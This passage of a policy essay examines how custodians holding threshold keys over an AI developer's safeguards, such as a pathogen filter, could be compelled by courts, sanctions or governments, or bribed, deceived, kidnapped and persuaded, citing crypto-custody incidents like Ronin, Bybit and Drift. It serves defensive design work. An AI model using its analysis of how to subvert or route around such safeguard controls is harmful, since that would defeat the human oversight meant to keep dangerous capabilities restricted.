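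The custody contract could itself be a link of this kind. If a Swiss standards body agrees to approve safeguards for a Californian company, and its signatures change how servers in California behave, a Californian court has an argument for hearing disputes about those signatures. The parties can agree in the contract to arbitrate their own disputes in a neutral country, but that agreement does not bind a government or an injured third party.

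Some courts order foreign companies to act even when they could not easily enforce the order. Debevoise's *Commercial Court Orders Crypto Exchange to Transfer Frozen Assets into Jurisdiction* (2023) describes a fraud victim who had won judgments against people outside England whose cryptocurrency was in two offshore accounts at the exchange Huobi. The court ordered the cryptocurrency to be converted into ordinary money and transferred to the court's funds office in England. The judge noted that English courts seldom order the transfer of frozen assets into the country, and required the order to specify exactly what would move. Huobi neither agreed to nor opposed the application, but had said it would cooperate. Debevoise concludes that this remedy depends on the exchange's cooperation. A custodian with nothing in England could refuse, although its directors might then have to avoid travelling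 there.

If a government can't compel a custodian directly, it can ask the authorities in the custodian's country for help. Mutual legal assistance treaties let one country request evidence from another for a criminal case. The receiving country checks the request against its own law and may refuse it if the conduct under investigation is not a crime there. An American review group estimated in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. A foreign prosecutor might describe a custodian's key as evidence, but could hardly describe a signature on a new pathogen filter that way. Private claimants have a similar problem, because courts enforce foreign judgments for money much more readily than foreign orders to do something.

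Some countries also forbid cooperation outside these channels. Article 271 of the Swiss criminal code punishes anyone who performs official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission. This gives a Swiss custodian a reason to refuse a direct American demand, but it helps much less if the custodian also has assets in America. In the *Aérospatiale* case (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a French law against supplying evidence did not stop American judges from ordering French companies to supply it. A custodian with links to two countries may therefore have to break the law of one of them.

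### Sanctions

A government can stop a company from using a foreign custodian even if it has no power over the custodian. American sanctions generally prohibit people and companies in the United States from providing services to a listed person or receiving services from them. If the Treasury listed one of the Swiss custodians, the company could not pay them and probably could not use their signature, although the verifier would still accept it.

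Sanctions therefore defeat the placement rule's protection against blocked changes. With two custodians at home, the United States needs only one more refusal to block every change, and sanctioning one foreign custodian has the same effect. It could also sanction three foreign custodians and take no action against the American ones. The rule still protects against forced approval, because sanctioning a custodian does not produce a signature.

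A sanctioned custodian may also lose everyday services. The United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025. The Associated Press reported three months later that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. Custodians should be able to sign and communicate without any provider from the company's home country. Reserve custodians should also be ready in case the company can no longer deal with one of the current ones.

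### Arbitrum and the creditors of North Korea

The Arbitrum Security Council's experience in 2026 shows how a court can restrain a group of key holders without establishing how many of them live in its jurisdiction. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) contains the council's account of the freeze that followed the Kelp DAO theft. Arbitrum receives messages from the Ethereum blockchain through a program called the Inbox. In one indivisible operation, the council replaced the Inbox with a version that could send a message in another person's name, used it to move 30,766 ether out of the thief's address, and restored the original. The ether stayed at the new address until holders of the ARB token voted through Arbitrum's governance to release it.

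The council dated the operation to 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on 21 April. The date must have been 20 April, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 a.m. on the 21st.

A comment below the announcement gives the council's threshold as 9-of-12. Several people who welcomed the rescue were also uneasy that the same function could be used to impersonate anyone and that the council had published no criteria for using it. One asked whether such an action required a request from the authorities, who had apparently made one here.

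The freeze gave North Korea's creditors an asset they could try to claim. According to the news site Unchained, the families held three unpaid judgments totalling more than $877 million before interest, so the ether would have covered about 8% of that. The Defiant's *Lawyer Attempts to Seize Frozen ETH Linked to Kelp Exploit* reports that their lawyer, Charles Gerstein, posted three writs of execution, which authorise the seizure of property, along with the restraining notice.

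Gerstein relied on a New York statute that prohibits anyone holding a debtor's property from transferring it. The prohibition lasts up to a year and covers property of the debtor that the holder acquires later. A creditor who names specific property that belongs to someone else must pay the owner for any damage. Gerstein addressed the notice to "Arbitrum DAO" and named none of the twelve council members. (A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, makes decisions through votes recorded on a blockchain.) The notice would have been worded the same way even if the council, under a 9-of-12 rule, had kept to three members per country.

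On 4 May the software company Aave LLC asked the court to cancel the notice. The lending service it works on had lost up to $230 million because of the theft, and the ether was meant to help repay users. According to yyctrader's *Aave Asks Court to Vacate Restraining Notice Targeting Recovered Kelp DAO Assets*, Aave argued that the ether had never belonged to North Korea, because a thief does not own stolen property. It also argued that the creditors had no admissible evidence that North Korea was behind the theft, only opinions posted on the internet. If the notice stayed, Aave wanted the creditors to deposit at least $300 million to cover the damage.

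Four days later, Judge Garnett issued a compromise order that let the ether move to Aave but kept it frozen. The order also protected the voters, other participants and whoever started the transaction. She left all other questions undecided, including the deposit and whether the creditors could have the money, yyctrader reported.

OneKey's *NY Judge Postpones Hearing on Aave's Bid to Unlock $71M* (2026) recounts the judge's order of 13 May, in which she found that Aave had not shown that the further losses it feared were real and imminent. She asked both sides for written arguments by 22 May and set a hearing for 5 June. She asked whether it mattered if the hacker had obtained the ether by theft or by fraud. The difference could matter a great deal, because a thief generally acquires no ownership, while a fraudster can acquire defective ownership of property that creditors may be able to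 claim. She also asked which claims had priority, and whether Aave or Arbitrum could identify the victims and divide the money among them. Neither of her May orders decided who owned the ether.

Her compromise worked because money can move while a claim to it continues. But once the company has loosened a pathogen filter, no promise by the company can preserve the position of someone who says the filter should have stayed strict. A judge who wanted to keep such a dispute open would probably have to leave the old filter in place, and the custodians' refusal already has that effect.

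### Suing a group that has no legal form

The creditors claimed that Arbitrum was a general partnership, which let them address one notice to everybody. Aave's lawyers said it was "flatly false" that courts had held such organisations to be partnerships, and they were right about the two cases the creditors cited, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* and *Samuels v. Lido DAO*. But in both cases, judges had found the partnership claim plausible enough for the lawsuit to continue, and in *Lido* the claim proceeded against three investment firms as alleged partners. Such defendants have to pay lawyers for years or settle, even if they might eventually win.

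A better precedent for serving an order through a forum is the 2022 lawsuit against Ooki DAO by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American financial regulator. The commission delivered the papers through the help box on the group's website and a post in its forum. The judge accepted this and treated the group as an unincorporated association that could be sued under its own name. Nobody appeared for Ooki DAO, and in 2023 the court issued a default judgment ordering it to pay $643,542.

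The seven custodians look more like an unincorporated association than a partnership, especially if they have a name, a website and a spokesperson. American law defines a partnership as an association of co-owners running a business for profit, but the custodians own nothing together and receive flat fees. An order against "the Safeguard Council" would give an American court no practical way to punish a custodian in Geneva who never leaves Switzerland. But it could frighten that custodian into silence, and it would expose the American custodians to the consequences of a decision made mostly by others.

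Separate contracts, with insurance for each custodian, seem better than a single company or foundation that employs the custodians and bears the liability. A single employer would protect their savings but undo the placement rule, because the courts of its home country could order it to instruct all seven. The trust that pays the custodians' fees does need a home country. If a court froze the trust, the custodians would lose their income and perhaps their lawyers, but the court would not gain their signatures.

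### The Binance theft and the Abu Dhabi orders

The council used the same method again on 30 October 2026, Hong Kong time, after the Binance theft. According to a machine-generated article, *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026), nine of the twelve members approved. The council froze about 74.6 million ARB tokens as well as the ether.

Binance asked Arbitrum's members on 5 November to return the assets. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the legal terms. Three Binance companies would indemnify the council members, the Arbitrum Foundation and the developer Offchain Labs without limit. New York law would govern the indemnity, and only courts in New York County could hear disputes about it. If a court order prohibited the transfer, Binance would suspend the proposal. The indemnity is far more generous than an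 escrow agent's usual terms, but a council member abroad who signed it would also accept the jurisdiction of those courts. The AI company's custodians could avoid such a link to New York if each used an insurer in their own country.

According to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026), members holding 160.6 million tokens had voted in favour by 2 December, more than the required 150 million. Voting was due to close on 4 December, followed by a delay of at least 18 days, so Binance could not receive the assets before 22 December even if the vote succeeded.

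By then, courts in two countries had intervened over the stolen money. EconoTimes' *U.S. Court Authorizes Seizure or Restraint of More Than $1.2 Billion* (2026) reported on 14 November that American authorities were also seeking forfeiture, which would transfer the assets to the government. Four days later, the court of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own legal system, issued a worldwide freezing order for up to $6.5 billion. The order has been described as one of the largest ever made (Nagraj, 2026, *Binance Abu Dhabi mega-injunction 'one of largest freezing orders ever made'*).

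CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026) reports that the Abu Dhabi order also required 18 outside firms, including World Liberty Financial and Circle, which issues a digital dollar, to keep the stolen tokens frozen. *Domstol fryser miljarder efter historiens största kryptokupp* (Colliander, 2026) notes that nobody accused these firms of a crime. They were useful to the court because they could freeze tokens, and the custodians would be useful in a similar way because they can sign.

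The Arbitrum Foundation agreed in principle to a consent order in Abu Dhabi, but releasing the coins still required a vote by the members. Divided control can therefore delay even a party that wants to comply. The New York creditors could also return. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft, and Gerstein's notice covers North Korean property that Arbitrum acquires later. If a court accepted that North Korea had an interest in the newly frozen coins, the notice might cover them, and a New York court could forbid a transfer that a court in Abu Dhabi had approved.

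English courts partly address such conflicts through the terms of their worldwide freezing orders. These orders normally do not bind third parties abroad until a local court has declared them enforceable, and they let a third party follow what it reasonably believes to be its obligations under local law. Abu Dhabi Global Market also applies English common law. A custodian that receives a foreign order should ask the court for both protections before raising any other argument.

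### Offshore trusts and duress clauses

Custodians could try to protect themselves with a duress clause, which removes a person's power over something as soon as a court orders them to use that power. People have tested such clauses for decades in offshore asset-protection trusts. Someone remains a beneficiary but transfers their money to a trustee in a country that gives little effect to foreign judgments. If a court at home orders the money returned, the clause requires the trustee to refuse.

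The best-known case is *FTC v. Affordable Media* (1999). Denyse and Michael Anderson set up a trust in the Cook Islands in 1995, with themselves and a local company as trustees. About two years later they became involved in a telemarketing scheme that promised investors a 50% return within months and turned out to be a fraud. When a federal judge ordered them to return their money to the United States, they asked the local company to send it. The company declared an event of duress, removed them as trustees and kept the money. The Andersons told the judge they could not comply, and he jailed them for contempt.

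The appeals court upheld his decision. It thought the Andersons' inability to comply was the intended result of their own conduct, and said the burden of proving impossibility is especially high with this kind of trust. But it did not decide whether impossibility can ever be a defence for people who created it themselves, because it did not believe the Andersons were powerless. They were also the trust's protectors, which let them overrule the local company about whether duress existed, and they had previously obtained more than $1 million from the trust to pay taxes.

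Another appeals court went further in 2002, holding that people who are responsible for their own inability to comply with a court order cannot use it as a defence. Stephan Lawrence, a bankrupt options trader, had put about $7 million into an offshore trust shortly before losing an arbitration worth some $20 million. He spent more than six years in jail. In 2008, however, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold Arline Grant in contempt. She had asked the trustees of two offshore trusts, which her husband had created in the 1980s, for the money to pay a tax judgment, and they had refused.

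### Would these cases reach an AI developer?

Suppose a court orders the AI company to loosen its pathogen filter for a government laboratory, and three foreign custodians refuse to sign. The company says it cannot comply. It set up the custody arrangement years earlier for safety reasons, when it had no dispute with anyone.

That timing helps less than one might expect, since the Andersons' trust also predated their fraud. The company's purpose is a better argument. The trust existed to frustrate judgments, whereas the custodians restrain the company every day, including when it wants a change and no court is involved. The Andersons could get money to pay their taxes but claimed they could not get it to repay their victims. A company that has repeatedly asked its custodians for changes and sometimes been refused can show that its inability is real and also works against its own interests.

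The judge would still ask what the company can do now. If its engineers can remove the verifier in an afternoon, the company can comply whatever the custodians decide. Its position is then much like that of the Andersons, who claimed to have given up control but had kept it through another role. The impossibility defence gets stronger as the technical barrier to acting without the custodians does. It becomes plausible only with encrypted weights, or with chips that accept only signed rules, because the company then has no ordinary means of going ahead alone.

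Even then, the company would have to prove that it had tried. It should ask the custodians promptly, support the request with whatever evidence the court has accepted, and keep their written reasons. A judge following the Lawrence decision could still reject the defence because the company had created the barrier itself. That reading seems too broad for a safety measure with a public purpose, and no court appears to have applied it to one. But relying on a judge's sympathy would be unwise if the contract requires the custodians to ignore American courts, because such a clause would make the arrangement look like an offshore trust. Moving keys abroad after a lawsuit has begun would look worse, and could amount to obstruction of justice.

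The custodians' contract can say, without mentioning courts, that a signature counts as approval only if it reflects the custodian's own judgment. The rule would then cover pressure from a judge, an employer or a criminal. The other custodians would decide whether someone had lost the freedom to use their own judgment. Unlike the Andersons, the person under pressure would have no vote and no power to restore their own position.

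When j custodians are under compulsion, the rest can sign a new list without them if n − j ≥ t. This is the same as j ≤ n − t, the limit against forced blockage. In a 5-of-7 group with at most two custodians per country, the other five can therefore remove two that one government controls, provided all five agree and no seat is empty.

Two forced signatures matter even though two people cannot approve a change alone, because the company then has to persuade only three of the other five custodians instead of five of all seven. If those three learn about the compulsion in time, they can withdraw their approval during the fourteen-day delay, which is faster than changing the list. The two custodians under orders can sign as the court requires, so they do not have to risk contempt to protect the filter.

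## Threats, bribes and deception aimed at custodians

Criminals, spy agencies and unscrupulous managers need five of the seven custodians to loosen the pathogen filter, or three to block a change, just as a court does. Unlike a court, they can pick the weakest custodians, approach them in secret and try another method if the first fails.

### Five approvals or three refusals

If every custodian could be bribed for $1 million, buying an approval would cost $5 million and buying a blockage would cost $3 million. Buying an approval also carries a higher risk of exposure because it takes more offers. If each custodian who receives an offer has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reports is 33% (0.8⁵) with five offers and 51% (0.8³) with three.

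A briber could pay less by choosing a change that reasonable people could support. If three custodians favour it without being bribed, the briber needs to bribe only two more, which would cost $2 million and have a 64% chance of staying secret. If two custodians already object to a change, one bribe is enough to block it.

| Method | To force an approval | To block a change |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery | Five people sign a file that others may examine | Three people fail to answer |
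| Threats | Five people stay afraid until the change takes effect | Three people stay afraid for as long as the blockage lasts |
| Deception | Five people misunderstand what they are signing | Three people distrust a good change |
| Theft | The thief copies five keys | The thief destroys three keys and their backups |

Blocking is easier to disguise, because a bribed custodian can pretend to be busy. Requiring custodians to give a reasoned answer by a deadline makes this harder. Blocking also usually gains the attacker less, since the old safeguards stay in force. An extortionist would gain much more from blocking if the company's chips needed five signatures to renew their licences.

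### Published names

Publishing the custodians' names lets outsiders check their independence and ask them to explain their decisions, but it also gives attackers a list of seven people to approach. CertiK's *Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks* (2026), a security firm's report on violence against cryptocurrency owners, observes that a public identity, which once built trust, can now be a liability. Attackers combine names with leaked databases to find addresses, relatives and travel habits. Lopp's *Bitcoin 2025 Wrench Attacks* suggests that some people were attacked a second time because the news had covered the first attack.

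Keeping the custodians' identities secret would make it harder for strangers to target them, but the AI company would probably learn their names while negotiating contracts and answering questions. Secrecy would then hide them from the public but not from the party with the strongest reason to influence them. A better compromise is to publish the organisations' names and their reasons for each decision, but not which employee operates the signing device or where it is. This does little to protect the retired judge, who serves as an individual.

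### How thieves got five of Ronin's nine signatures

The company Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for its game Axie Infinity. Nine servers, called validators, each had a signing key, and any five could approve withdrawals from the bridge that held users' deposits. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, attackers used targeted phishing to compromise one Sky Mavis employee, then used that access to get into the company's systems. This gave them four keys, because Sky Mavis ran four of the validators.

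The fifth signature came from Axie DAO, a separate organisation. In November 2021 it had let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf to cope with a rush of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. On 23 March 2022 the attackers used it to complete a quorum and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC (a digital dollar), together worth roughly $600 million.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators kept falling behind the others. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight, which makes forgery harder but lets any two of the nine validators block every withdrawal. Ronin called the small number of validators the root cause and planned to have more than 100. But who owned the validators seems to have mattered more than how many there were. If each of the nine had had an independent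 operator, the attackers would have needed five break-ins, whereas a single break-in might be enough to control 100 validators in one company's systems.

The stolen coins moved on a public blockchain, yet Sky Mavis noticed the theft only six days later, after a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The custodians' public log would not help either if nobody read it, so outside organisations should receive an alert about every new entry and have someone on duty to check it. This monitoring takes work, and if the log names the signers, a briber can use it to confirm that each one did what they were paid to do.

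### What Bybit's signers approved

On 21 February 2025, thieves robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without stealing its signing keys. At least three people had to approve each transfer from Bybit's main ether wallet, which they did through a web page run by another firm, Safe. Bybit (2025) reported that the attackers had used a Safe developer's credentials and that investigators found no break-in at Bybit. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs how the attackers' altered version of the page worked.

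1. The page checked whether the visitor was about to sign for Bybit's wallet. For everyone else, it worked normally.
2. When a Bybit signer approved a routine transfer, the page saved the details and sent a different instruction to the signer's wallet.
3. After the signer approved it, the page put the original details back next to the new signature, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer.
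4. Once they had enough signatures, the attackers submitted the transaction. It replaced the program that controlled the wallet with their own, and they took more than $1.4 billion.

The signers' own wallets may have displayed the real instruction, but mostly as unreadable digits. The most important difference was an operation code of 1 instead of the usual 0, and Bybit had legitimately approved a transaction with that code five weeks earlier. The signers all trusted the same web page and did not check, so requiring three of them gave almost no extra protection.

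Each of the AI company's custodians should therefore compute the hash and view the proposed change on a device that the company did not supply, using software that the other custodians do not use. This works well for a change to a filter's cut-off, since a small screen can show that 60 will become 70. Nobody can read new weights on a screen, so the custodians have to run their own tests on them. Maintaining several sets of tools is expensive, and a busy custodian will be tempted to use the company's summary instead.

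Rivas and colleagues also note that Bybit's wallet could run arbitrary programs, although the exchange needed only simple transfers. The custodians could likewise approve changes to a single setting through a separate, limited form of approval, so that even someone who deceived all seven could not use it to replace any other file.

### Drift and approvals that did not expire

On 1 April 2026 attackers took about $285 million from Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, using signatures they had collected in advance. Any two of the five members of Drift's Security Council could hand over control of the exchange. BlockSec (2026) concluded that the attackers had used phishing or misleading requests to get two members to sign. A Solana transaction normally has to go through within about 90 seconds, but the attackers used a feature that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely.

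How the attackers reached the signers is less certain. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that the attack was not quite the usual manipulation of people's trust, but the security firm Range said the attackers spent months building relationships in person. Range sells protection against such attacks, but its account is more detailed and fits better with the signers' cooperation.

Drift changed its council on 27 March, while the attack was under way. According to Blockaid, another security firm, the new council still required two of five signatures and had no delay before a decision took effect. The research firm Four Pillars reports that the attackers regained access to the signers after the change. Rotation makes a stolen key useless but does not stop someone who has befriended the people holding the keys. It also leaves the group less experienced, and new members may not know which requests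 are unusual.

The version numbers in the AI company's manifest would partly prevent this kind of attack, because an unused approval for version 43 becomes useless once version 44 is running. Until then, someone could keep the approval and use it at a convenient moment. The verifier should therefore reject any approval that the company has not installed within 30 days. This expiry cannot stop a running model, because it affects only unused approvals.

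### Violence against key holders

Security firms call the use of force to obtain keys or coins a wrench attack, after a cartoon in which a $5 wrench defeats strong encryption. CertiK's *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* lists 72 verified attacks worldwide in 2025, including 25 kidnappings, up from 41 attacks and 15 kidnappings in 2024. DL News (2026) reported other counts for 2025, ranging from about 55 by the analysis firm TRM Labs to more than 70 by the bitcoin developer Jameson Lopp.

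CertiK counted another 52 attacks in the first half of 2026. Sixteen were kidnappings and 20 were home invasions, compared with only one home invasion it had found in the same months of 2025. France accounted for 33 of the 52, though its interior minister put the number at 77. CertiK includes only incidents it can verify from public sources, and many victims never report an attack.

On 21 January 2025 kidnappers took David Balland, a co-founder of the wallet maker Ledger, and his wife from their home in France. They demanded €10 million in cryptocurrency, cut off one of his fingers and sent a video of it to his business associates. Police freed the couple within about two days. A signing threshold would have offered little protection against this method, because the kidnappers put pressure on colleagues who were still free. Someone who kidnapped one of the seven custodians could send a video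 to the other six and demand their signatures.

CertiK warns that attackers may target a key holder's spouse, parents, children or assistants, who are easier to reach than the key holder. The custodians' security budget therefore has to cover their families too.

These counts do not measure the danger that the custodian of a safeguard key would face. A robber can move stolen bitcoin within minutes, but a signature on a pathogen filter is useful only to someone who wants a looser filter and can obtain four more signatures. Such people are probably fewer than bitcoin robbers, but they may include states and organised groups that are more patient.

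### Delays and duress signals

A post on the blog of the custody firm Casa says that anyone who can spend their bitcoin within minutes can be forced to do so just as quickly, and recommends having no immediate access to most of one's money. The fourteen-day delay proposed for court orders would also prevent immediate access. If exactly five custodians have signed, any one of them can cancel the approval by withdrawing, so attackers would have to control all five for two weeks. However, kidnappers who know about the delay may hold their victims longer.

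The emergency procedure weakens this protection, because it lets three custodians loosen a filter for 72 hours without a delay. Attackers would rather threaten three people for an afternoon than five people for two weeks. One remedy is to let any of the other four custodians cancel an emergency approval. A captured or stubborn custodian could then obstruct help during an outbreak, but the company could still ask for five ordinary signatures.

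A duress signal lets a victim appear to cooperate while secretly warning others. The safer method is to produce a real signature and send the warning separately, perhaps by using an agreed phrase in a call to another custodian. If a second PIN made the custodian's device produce a false signature instead, an attacker with a laptop would discover the trick, because anyone can test a signature against the custodian's public key. After a warning, the delay before the transaction takes effect gives the group time to call the police and cancel the approval.

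Regular check-ins would also reveal that a custodian had disappeared or been arrested, as Multichain's chief executive was, even if the custodian could not send a signal. But they would cause false alarms, because people forget phrases and miss calls.

CertiK's report for 2025 recommends a decoy wallet with a small but plausible sum that the owner can surrender. The same report describes how kidnappers in the United Arab Emirates tortured Roman and Anna Novak in October 2025 and killed them when the wallets the victims opened contained less than expected. Nothing indicates that these were decoys, but the case shows the danger of disappointing an attacker. A custodian's best protection may be a rule that one signature alone achieves nothing. The rule must be widely known, because it can only deter attackers who believe it before they attack.

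### Meeting in person and the Shatter Secrets design

In 2018, Atwater and Goldberg at the University of Waterloo in Canada designed a way for travellers to be unable to unlock their own devices at a border. Their paper, *Shatter Secrets*, describes the steps.

1. Before leaving, the traveller uses a second device to split the laptop's decryption key into shares. It encrypts the shares with another key, which stays on the device.
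2. The device sends one encrypted share to each of several friends at the destination, then erases the laptop's key and all its copies of the shares.
3. The traveller crosses the border with both devices, but without the information needed to unlock the laptop.
4. At the destination, the traveller meets enough of the friends, perhaps two of three, and touches each one's phone with the second device. It collects and decrypts the shares and recovers the key.

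The phones transfer the shares by NFC, the short-range radio used for contactless payments. This is meant to stop border agents from impersonating the traveller and asking the friends to read out their shares over the phone. The friends cannot unlock the laptop without the traveller because their shares are encrypted.

Several kinds of compulsion remain. The agents can refuse entry or detain the traveller, since the design cannot guarantee a completed journey. They can also copy both devices at the border, let the traveller go and then compel the friends one by one. Atwater and Goldberg hope the friends' rights as citizens would protect them, but a kidnapper would not respect those rights. Someone could also follow the traveller and seize the laptop after the last meeting. A violent attacker may not believe the traveller is powerless, so Atwater and Goldberg want the software to make this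 obvious.

The project produced a working Android prototype. The Canadian non-profit Open Privacy adopted the project in September 2018 and planned research with journalists and activists in Iran, Venezuela and Zimbabwe, but had found no funding as of 2019.

Custodians could be required to meet before signing. If each custodian's signing device worked only after direct contact with another custodian's device, a burglar could not obtain a signature from one person at home. Meeting would also give custodians a chance to notice that a colleague is frightened, though the Drift attackers reportedly met people in person too. The drawbacks are travel and slower repairs. Bringing five custodians together would also put them within reach of one court or one gang, so they should meet in pairs at different places.

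### Destroying the key

The most extreme defence is for custodians to destroy their signing keys and all backups, so that they have nothing to surrender. If all seven did this after approving version 42, no threat or bribe could make them approve version 43. It would be enough for three to do so, because the remaining four could neither approve a change nor appoint replacements.

They would also lose the ability to repair anything. If the pathogen filter refused ordinary hospital questions, it would do so permanently. An emergency tightening would lapse after 30 days because five custodians could no longer confirm it. If someone broke the signature algorithm, the group could not approve a new one. Keeping a secret backup would solve these problems but give attackers a target again.

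Apple took a limited form of this step with the HSMs that protect backups of iCloud Keychain, its password-storage service. The HSMs destroy a customer's backup after ten failed attempts to enter the code. Changing that rule would require administrator cards, which Apple has destroyed, according to its security documentation. Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, told the Black Hat conference in 2016 that the company had put the cards through a blender.

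Because the cards were destroyed, nobody can threaten an Apple employee into using them, but Apple can't use them to fix a fault either. It can set up new HSMs and ask customers to make new backups, because the passwords are still on their phones. Apple also writes the software that decides which HSMs a phone trusts, so an attacker could try to get Apple to direct phones to new HSMs with weaker rules. Destroying the cards therefore protects existing backups much better than future ones.

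Destroying keys makes sense only for a narrow rule that nobody should ever relax. For example, custodians could approve a small, separate filter that blocks instructions for making smallpox, then destroy its keys and keep all the others. Even then, an attacker might suspect that a custodian had kept a copy, and the custodian could not prove otherwise.

### Impersonation and persuasion by AI

The Binance theft of October 2026 began with months of deception. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's own account. In June an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered tool. Binance replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they contacted another engineer, who was looking for a job, and interviewed him several times, including on a video call with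 a supposed chief executive. They then gave him a coding test that contained malware. On 29 October the attackers used stolen credentials to attack the service that signed Binance's transfers.

Constantin does not report that AI generated the face or voice in that call, and people could have carried out the whole deception without it. AI could greatly reduce the work involved. To deceive five custodians, an attacker needs five convincing stories, perhaps in several languages, and has to sustain them for months. In its report for 2025, CertiK predicted that AI agents would manage thousands of fake relationships at once and that criminals would fake video calls from relatives who had supposedly been kidnapped. These are forecasts from a firm that sells security services, but fake calls would spare criminals much of the effort of kidnapping, because they would not need to find the relative.

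In June 2025, someone used an AI voice to imitate the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in messages to foreign ministers and American politicians. The attempts apparently failed. Custodians can protect themselves by never acting on an incoming call, calling back on a number they already have, and agreeing on code words in person. These precautions take a few minutes per request and work even if the imitation is perfect.

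Persuasion is harder to guard against, since custodians have to listen to arguments to do their job. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate social and political questions online. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4. However, these were short debates between strangers, while custodians can take weeks, test the files and consult experts.

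The AI company could still tailor its arguments to each custodian's past decisions. The custodians should therefore refuse private lobbying and require the company to send every argument to all seven, so that the auditing firm also sees a claim written for the medical charity. The custodians' own AI assistants pose the same kind of risk as Bybit's web page did. If five custodians ask the same model to summarise a change, one misleading summary can produce a quorum. Custodians should use models from different developers, and none from the company whose change they are judging.

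## Government pressure on the developer instead of the custodians

A government that wants the pathogen filter removed can tell the AI company to run the model on servers without a verifier, or to train a new model without the filter. It then doesn't have to persuade or threaten custodians in four countries. Their continued refusal would have no effect, because the government would be using a version they had never been shown.

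### Four American powers

No US law appears to deal with divided keys for AI safeguards, so officials would have to rely on a more general power.

| Power | What the government can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Make a company accept defence orders and fill them first | A supplier may reject an order for something it does not supply |
| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners can use a model | They restrict supply and cannot order the company to build anything |
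| Procurement terms | Set conditions and exclude suppliers that reject them | The company can give up the business |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block or direct dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest | The president must declare an emergency over a largely foreign threat |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to giving the government power to demand an unfiltered model. Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order under the Act risks a year in prison. The Act also protects companies from claims for damages when they obey, so the custodians probably could not sue the AI company for breaking their contract.

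The Act's reach may depend on how the gate works. If an engineer can switch the filter off in ten minutes, the company will struggle to argue that the unfiltered model is a product it does not supply. That argument is much stronger if the weights can be decrypted only with the custodians' help, because the government would then in effect be ordering a new model that takes months to train. No court appears to have ruled on the point. Congress also has to renew most of the Act periodically.

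Without a statute, a president has little other legal authority to rely on. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

The 1977 emergency powers law is meant for foreign threats, and an American company's filter is hardly one. Foreign custodians could weaken the company's defence on that point. The government could argue that a Swiss standards body's contractual veto is a foreign interest in the model, then forbid the company to honour it. That reading seems strained, and the Supreme Court interpreted the law narrowly in February 2026, when it held that it does not authorise tariffs.

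### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order did not mention Americans, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic presumably had no reliable way to tell its users' nationalities. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown that same night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

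According to Anthropic's explanation, summarised in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). In a notice reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic promised to begin restoring access the next day. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added more safeguards in the meantime.

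In this case the government wanted stricter safeguards. The AI company in the example could have complied alone, because it can always add a filter without its custodians. An unsigned filter lapses after 30 days unless five custodians confirm it, and this dispute lasted 18 days. But five of the seven custodians live abroad, and under such an order the company could not have let them test the model. If the order had lasted past the 30-day deadline, the custodians abroad would have had to confirm a filter they had never tried or let it lapse. The 30 days should therefore stop running while a legal order keeps custodians from doing their work.

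Commerce could use the same power to make the company loosen a filter, by refusing a licence until the company agreed. It would need a national security or foreign policy reason, but courts would have little opportunity to examine that reason because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review.

### "All lawful uses"

The Pentagon tried to make the developer Anthropic give up restrictions that the company considered essential. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the dispute.

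American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop its restrictions and permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

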